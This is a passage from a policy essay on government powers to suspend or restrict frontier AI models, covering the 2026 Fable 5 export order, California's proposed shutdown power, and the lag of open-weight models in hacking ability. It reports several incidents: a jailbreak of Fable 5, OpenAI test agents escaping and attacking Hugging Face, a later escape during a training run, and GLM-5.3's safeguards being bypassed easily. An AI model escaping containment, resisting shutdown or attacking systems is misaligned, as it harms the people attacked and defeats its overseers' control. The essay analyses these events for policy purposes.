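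The Commission is at least getting the means to check companies' claims. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, and has added 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, with safeguards against using it for hacking. Mythos 5, available to fewer customers, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026,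 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found one for Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

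Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company also argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026). If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension gave the public little protection, because an attacker could have switched to one of them.

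The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the letter to nearly everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. It did not specify in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

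Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. People who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not the model's weights. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens an argument Commerce could make, that the answers release the technology because a rival can train its own model on enough of them (distillation). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

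The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Such challenges are hard to win because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for and deal with security problems, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

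The episode shows that a government with some legal authority can get a model withdrawn in an afternoon and then bargain over its return. It is weaker evidence that the government can tell which models to withdraw. Eleven days after Commerce lifted the controls, another company's agents began attacking Hugging Face. The attack came from an internal test rather than a customer's jailbreak.

### Other powers in American law

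The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act might cover a foreign government's use of an American model, but it is poorly suited to an American company's escaped agents, because that threat comes from inside the country. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review. The journal therefore considers the act an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export law.

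The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to prioritise government contracts. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could try to use the allocation power to take computing power away from a dangerous training run. But Congress wrote the act mainly to get things produced, and a company ordered to stop would have a good argument that the act did not allow it.

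California's governor can also proclaim a state of emergency when there is extreme peril to people or property in the state, and the law names cyberterrorism as a possible cause. He can then use the state's full police power, as Newsom did when he closed businesses during the Covid pandemic. An order to switch off a model that was attacking Californian hospitals would plausibly be lawful. It is much less clear that the governor could act on a warning before an attack had started, or respond to an attack on a company in another state. Newsom's advisers recommended a new power, so they probably didn't want to rely on this one.

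### What California proposes

The November proposal would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, UA.News reports, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened and update the state's safety guidance.

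The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the problem itself, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have to work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check these procedures, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This preparation may be more useful than the state's power to intervene, since a company could use it in the first minutes of an incident without waiting for an order.

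"Compelling evidence" isn't one of the usual American standards of proof, so legislators would need to define it. They would also need to specify who decides. A governor can act quickly and answers to voters but has political interests, while a technical agency may judge the evidence better but take longer to act.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative that would instead create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The commission could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's planned expansion of its AI capabilities. It could also fine a company up to 20% of its California revenue. The Office estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies. A commission like this would be more useful when a danger can be seen in advance, but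 it would have to make many more decisions, most of them about models that never cause a disaster.

### How much authority adds to a warning

The invented example from the discussion of decision theory can also include a shutdown. A new model has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that does 100 units of harm, and preparing adds 4 to the government's losses but removes 60% of the harm. Suppose a shutdown costs 15 and prevents the attack completely. The lowest expected losses are then:

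| Available responses | No warning | Warning catches 60% of attacks, with no false alarms | Perfect warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 8 | 6.64 | 4.4 |
| Preparation or shutdown | 8 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

Without a warning, the power to order a shutdown adds nothing, because shutting down every model leads to a loss of 15 and preparing every time leads to a loss of only 8. With a perfect warning, the power cuts the expected loss from 4.4 to 1.5, which raises the value of the warning from 3.6 to 6.5. The shutdown power that critics want and the better reporting that defenders want therefore make each other more valuable.

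Warnings in practice include false alarms. If *p* is the chance that an attack is coming, given the evidence, preparing brings an expected loss of 4 + 40*p*. A shutdown costs 15 either way, so it is the better choice when

$$15 < 4 + 40p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.275$$

Suppose a warning system catches 90% of attacks but also raises the alarm in 20% of harmless cases. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is

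$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Officials should order the shutdown, even though two out of three such orders will prove unnecessary. If a court took "compelling evidence" to mean that an attack was more likely than not, officials could only prepare. A law could address this by allowing temporary restrictions that cause little disruption on weaker evidence, while keeping the high standard for a complete shutdown.

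### Favouritism and secrecy

A power that officials can justifiably use on a one-in-three chance is easy to abuse, because a mistake about a company isn't evidence of bad motives. The Fable order immediately raised suspicions of abuse. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but that request was much milder than the Fable order.

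A senior official gave a different explanation in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem and lost the government's trust. Both explanations could be partly true. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), pointed out that the order did not rest on "any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Without such thresholds, nobody could check whether Commerce had treated Anthropic as it would have treated a company it liked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that private, one-off directives leave the public uninformed about the threat itself.

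These objections to how the government used its power don't show that it should have none. In an essay earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. California's proposal includes some protection, since developers could go to court and Cal OES would have to investigate each order afterwards. But Cal OES belongs to the administration that would give the orders, so an inquiry by an independent body would be more convincing.

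### Whether companies would report less

A shutdown power would make companies more careful, because a suspension can cost them far more than SB 53's penalties. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $986 million if it couldn't sell anything for 18 days. Avoiding even a small chance of that loss would justify spending a lot on a secure test environment.

The same sum gives the company a reason not to report incidents. If reporting an incident brought a 1% chance of such a suspension, the expected cost would be almost $10 million, about ten times the maximum penalty for failing to report. The power could therefore reduce the information governments need in order to use it. Companies might also let fewer outsiders test their models, because the Fable order began with a finding by Anthropic's own partner.

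Fines on the European scale would largely fix this. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for the same company, so even if only one concealed incident in ten came to light, concealing an incident would cost an expected $60 million. California could also promise not to order a shutdown over an incident that a company has reported promptly and contained. Its proposal comes close to this by letting the developer act first. Independent testers with direct access would also help.

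### July 2026, day by day

Even a government with all these powers could have used them only once someone knew what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Most useful order | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI had detected irregular activity | OpenAI secures its test environment before running more hacking tests | SB 53 did not clearly require a report, and California had no such power |
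| 11–13 July | Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source | None that would have reached OpenAI | Nobody had connected the attack with OpenAI |
| 16 July | The public knew about the attack | Every large developer searches its logs for matching activity | No state agency had a quick way to demand this from all of them |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI, and then the public, knew the source | OpenAI stops similar tests until an outsider has approved the environment | A court order would have taken time, and emergency powers were untested |
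| From 2 August | The same | The Commission demands records and evaluates the models | The act's exemption for testing, which the Commission and some lawyers read differently |

No shutdown order could have stopped the attack, because nobody yet knew its source. An order on 16 July to search logs might have found the source up to four days sooner. Legislators could grant the power to order such searches even if they rejected a shutdown power, because a search order would require information without restricting any model.

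The best chance of prevention came in May. But "irregular activity" would probably not have met California's proposed standard of compelling evidence, unless OpenAI's records showed something much more alarming than the company has acknowledged. An official with a weaker power, such as the power to require a safety check before the next test, could have acted on less evidence. The European Commission's power to demand corrections is closer to this weaker kind, but it took effect 20 days after the intrusion ended.

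California's proposed power might not have applied after 20 July either, because the state would act only if a company couldn't or wouldn't, and OpenAI was already taking steps to contain its agents. An export order like the one for Fable 5 would have been even less useful, because OpenAI's American employees could have continued the tests.

The power to restrict models would probably have made the most difference between July and September. The escape during a training run on 20 September came 61 days after OpenAI announced its link to the attack. If the state had been able to set conditions in late July, it could have required training runs to stop automatically when the company's monitoring detected an escape. The September run did not stop automatically. The phrase "least restrictive measure" may be broad enough to allow such a condition, but the proposed order would end when the immediate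 danger does. Legislators who want to prevent a second escape would need to let some conditions stay in force longer.

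## What governments can do once equivalent models are open

A shutdown order works only on a company that still controls its model. Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and then published the weights, so anyone can run the model without Z.ai's help or permission. No order to Z.ai can change the copies people already have. A government worried about such a model has to focus on the next release, the computers and materials that users need, or the users themselves. The open-weight lag is roughly how long the government has before the abilities of today's best closed models become available with open weights.

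### How far open models are behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate was based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two more than eight months apart, so similar gaps in ability can correspond to quite different lengths of time.

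Estimates of the lag in hacking ability vary more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones and found a lag of 4 to 7 months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. In September the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the same model in October.

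The type of test explains part of this spread. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step simulated company network AISI had also used for Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

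Open models' lag in hacking has probably shortened since 2025, but it isn't a reliable guide to when they will catch up. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.

### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

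On 1 July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 detected software flaws roughly as well as Mythos. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments could be right, because finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack.

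GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview can. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making its own restricted release look wise. But Z.ai's figures also suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to the leading models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and came third, behind those two, on a test of exploiting them.

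GLM-5.3 did less well in tests of longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. The lag estimates also differ on whether Mythos Preview has been matched. Counting back from August, NIST's four months leads to April, when Anthropic announced the model, but Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months leads to January or February, before the announcement.

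About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open model has come close to it at turning flaws into working attacks, but has not clearly matched it at completing long attacks. The difference may not matter much to someone defending a small company's network.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A model's weights are files, and every copy is complete. A copy runs on the user's own machines without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off, update it or see how anyone uses it. If the developer deletes the original, the copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on.

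Most safeguards, such as monitoring requests and banning customers, run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to copies of the model that other people run. The main safeguard that remains is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the weights, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily.

Attackers may not need to remove an open model's safeguards. AISI's testers had little trouble with refusals from the open models they evaluated. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Fasano and colleagues usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. Developers can do somewhat more before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This works better for biology than for hacking, because the skill of finding software flaws is hard to separate from ordinary programming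 skill.

### The 2024 advice to watch and be ready

American officials studied this problem before open models were good at hacking. In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The study found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights then or to rule out restrictions in the future, so it advised against immediate restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against thresholds, and stay ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to certain models.

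The federal government did the monitoring but doesn't appear to have kept itself ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged companies to release open models. CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, has since tested each of the leading Chinese open models, much as the NTIA recommended. But officials do not seem to have said how capable a model would have to be before a test result led to action. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Washington was considering a ban on open-weight models in August 2026. The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Like California under SB 53, the federal government therefore learns about dangerous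 models without having decided who should do what.

The NTIA gave its advice when Meta, an American company, had just released one of the strongest open models. By May 2026, the highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's figures was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with 151.6 points, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Even if a government had followed all of the NTIA's advice, most of the relevant developers would now be outside its jurisdiction.

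### What each action can still reach

| Action | Who has to comply | Legal basis | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or delaying the next release | The developer | Law of the developer's own country; elsewhere, only a request | None |
| Takedown duties | Hosting sites | Mostly new legislation | Copies become harder to find |
| Customer checks and chip controls | Cloud companies and chip sellers | Export-control law | Copies become harder to run on a large scale |
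| Bans on government use | Officials and contractors | A government's control over its own systems | None outside government |
| Screening of DNA orders | Makers of synthetic DNA | Legislation or conditions on research funding | Biological misuse becomes harder |
| Prosecution | People who commit crimes with a model | Existing criminal law | Some users are deterred |
| Agreements between states | Other governments | Diplomacy | None, unless the other government acts |

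### Holding back the next model

Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, and Axios reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for hacking. The delay suggests open developers are willing to restrain themselves a little. But two weeks leaves very little time for repairs, given how slowly specialists worked through the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

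Governments can also use the interval between a model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. The assessment counted as early warning because the release could still have been stopped. But if the result had been alarming, the UK and US governments could only have asked Moonshot to wait.

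The company might well have refused. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese developers have won trust and users worldwide by publishing their weights, at some cost in revenue. A long delay would take away much of that advantage.

A US government order to an American developer would have more force, though its legal basis is uncertain. American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has published for anyone to use. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, and it isn't settled whether model weights qualify. Congress could create a clearer power, but that power would apply only to the American part of the market.

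China's government has power over Z.ai and Moonshot, and may be starting to use it. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal includes 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that discover vulnerabilities. Companies already have to register certain exports in advance while the ministries work on the final list.

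It isn't clear whether putting weights online counts as an export. ChinaTalk lists licensing Chinese technology abroad among the acts that require registration, and a free licence that any foreigner can accept might qualify. If it does, Beijing could delay an open release when no other government could. But its reason for doing so might not be safety. In recent years China has mostly used this list for goods such as rare earths, where its dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

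### Duties on hosting sites

Most people download open models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face. Governments could require these sites to remove a dangerous model or briefly hold new uploads for review. In the United States, this would probably need new legislation, because current law shields websites from most liability for what their users upload.

Takedowns achieve little by themselves, as Meta found in 2023. It gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody shared the weights over a peer-to-peer network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model remained easy to get. Removal is harder still when a developer has published its weights on purpose, because the developer will not help find copies and some of the sites hosting them are in China.

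A duty to check new uploads would work better than a duty to remove old ones, because the check happens before copying starts. It could also keep the most popular sites free of versions modified to remove the safeguards. That would deter casual users, but serious attackers would find another source.

### Chips and cloud computers

The US government has focused mostly on computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules cover certain data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Some operators that already rent to these companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing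 could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

These rules don't affect GLM-5.3, but they could lengthen the lag for later models. VOA cites a Reuters source who said the restrictions could delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

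Slower releases can add months to the time it takes open models to match a closed model's capability. Suppose each new open model is four months behind the closed frontier on the day it comes out. If the developer releases one every six months, a capability that just misses one release will arrive in the next, after a lag of 10 months. With a release every twelve months, the longest lag is 16 months. Competitors can fill some of these gaps, and the rules won't affect them all equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

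American companies also want to stop distillation, in which other developers train models on the answers of the companies' own models. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mostly slow minor updates in the near term, while limits on computing would have a major effect on flagship models. But export controls slow a developer's harmless products as much as its dangerous ones. People also get around them. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China.

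Cloud companies could also watch for customers who misuse a model that is already public. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A cloud company can suspend an account once it notices an attack, but an attack doesn't need enough computing to look suspicious. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year, after which an attacker may not need a cloud company.

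### Government bans, DNA orders and criminal law

Australia, Taiwan, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices in early 2025, soon after it became popular. Officials were mainly worried that the app would send data to China. A ban addresses that worry quite well, and governments can impose it without any power over DeepSeek. It does almost nothing to stop attackers from using an open model, since it covers only government devices. Extending the ban to copies run on an agency's own servers is less justified on privacy grounds, because those copies send nothing to DeepSeek, and it would deprive the agency of a cheap tool.

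Controls on physical materials remain much more effective after a model is released. A model may explain how to make a dangerous virus, but the user still has to obtain DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies, which can check both the order and the customer. Rules that the US government drew up in 2024 told federally funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise them. Such rules don't cover a private buyer who uses a company that doesn't screen, or a supplier abroad, so a general legal duty to screen would be stronger. The screening software also needs updating. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing software missed many of them, and they worked with suppliers on a fix. Hacking offers no similar point of control, because an attacker needs only a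 computer and an internet connection.

Prosecutors don't need a new law for most serious misuse. Breaking into a computer is a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act whichever model the attacker used, and federal law also prohibits making biological weapons. Neither the lag nor the developer's nationality changes this. The difficulty is finding and arresting offenders. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states already use AI tools in their cyber operations, and criminal charges have little effect on someone whose own government protects him. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

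### Talks with Beijing

Because the leading open developers are Chinese, an agreement with China could in principle achieve more than all the measures aimed at websites and users. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments were due to talk again by November.

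Neither side promised to restrict any model. The channel could still carry a specific warning, such as that tests of a newly launched Chinese model had found a dangerous ability and that its weights were due out in 11 days. To act on it, China would have to believe the test results and see the risk as its own problem too. It has some reason to see the risk that way, because anyone can also use an open model to attack Chinese hospitals and banks. The export proposal came three weeks after the summit, but there is no public sign that the talks led to it.

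A delay would be easier to agree on than a ban. If Chinese developers routinely published weights three months after launch, they would keep most of the popularity that openness brings, and defenders everywhere could use the model through Z.ai's or Moonshot's servers during those months. American companies would have to offer something in return, probably access to their own models for Chinese defenders, which current American policy makes unlikely.

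### Open models as tools of defence

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. It could run the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send records of the intrusion to another company. This mattered more than it seemed at the time, because nobody yet knew which developer's agents were responsible.

The features of open models that worry governments are also useful to defenders. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and the provider's inability to change or withdraw the model. A security team that depended on GLM-5.2 would still have had its model when Washington's export order took Fable 5 offline in June. Open models can also be cheaper. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a secondhand account in Russian, describes tests by the company Vals in which DeepSeek's open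 model completed 73% of simulated network attacks and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81%. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model, so defenders on small budgets have a strong reason to choose the open one.

Open models are most helpful to the organisations that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing, such as water utilities and small banks. But attackers get the model on the same day, so defenders have no head start. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored explicit instructions to get correct answers, which is risky in a program with access to a hospital's network.

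Events in the autumn of 2026 gave some support to both sides. In October, companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks that the strain on emergency responders "seems like the system working", since more people are now repairing flaws. The number of disclosed flaws can't show whether defenders or attackers are gaining, because it rises when either gets better at finding them.

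### What a short lag does to the value of a warning

The invented example can show how much diffusion takes away from a government that can restrain only closed developers. There is again a 10% chance of an attack that does 100 units of harm, now spread evenly over a year. Restraining the developer costs 4 and removes 60% of the harm, but only until an equivalent open model appears. If the lag is four months, restraint removes 60% of a third of the harm, or 20%. With a perfect warning, the government restrains the developer only when an attack is coming, and its expected loss is

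$$0.1 \times (4 + 80) = 8.4$$

Without a warning, restraining the developer every time would lead to a loss of 12, so the government does better to do nothing and accept a loss of 10. The warning is worth 1.6, but would be worth 3.6 if no open model appeared during the year.

| Open-weight lag | Expected loss without a warning | Expected loss with a perfect warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
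| 1 month | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 months | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The value of a warning therefore varies widely across AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. The table also gives a rough value for chip controls. If they lengthened the lag from 4 months to 7, they would reduce the expected loss after a perfect warning by 1.5, not counting the cost of the controls.

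### Whether authority over closed developers is still worth having

Some people will conclude from this that authority over closed developers is pointless, because restricting their models seems to postpone most of the harm instead of preventing it. Customers who lose access to a closed model may also switch to an open one, where nobody monitors requests or bans attackers, so a government could end up punishing the companies with better safeguards.

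When a warning is reliable, restraint still does more good than harm, even if an equivalent open model follows four months later. Restricting access to a closed model may also slow the developers who train on its answers. Some dangers don't depend on which models people can download. An order to secure OpenAI's test environment before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, would have been just as useful whether or not GLM-5.2 existed.

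The better conclusion is that a short lag makes early notice more valuable, as long as someone uses the time for measures that don't depend on controlling the model. Suppose that preparation also costs 4, removes 60% of the harm once it is finished, and takes four months. After a perfect warning, the expected losses are:

| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Restraint of the closed developer until the open model appears | 8.4 |
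| Preparation that begins when the closed model is released | 6.4 |
| Both of these | 4.8 |
| Preparation alone, begun four months before release | 4.4 |

Warning governments four months earlier does slightly more good than giving them the power to restrain the developer, and the benefit lasts after the open model arrives. The figures are based on preparation taking four months, which is optimistic for hospitals with old equipment and far too optimistic for biological defences. If preparation takes longer, the date of the warning matters even more. A warning this early would have to come from the developer's internal tests.

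Some of the most useful preparation addresses specific weaknesses, such as the delay between publishing a security repair and sending it to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the repairs but had not yet sent them to users. Software makers could close much of that gap by publishing a repair only when users can install it, whereas no restriction on a closed model would close it.
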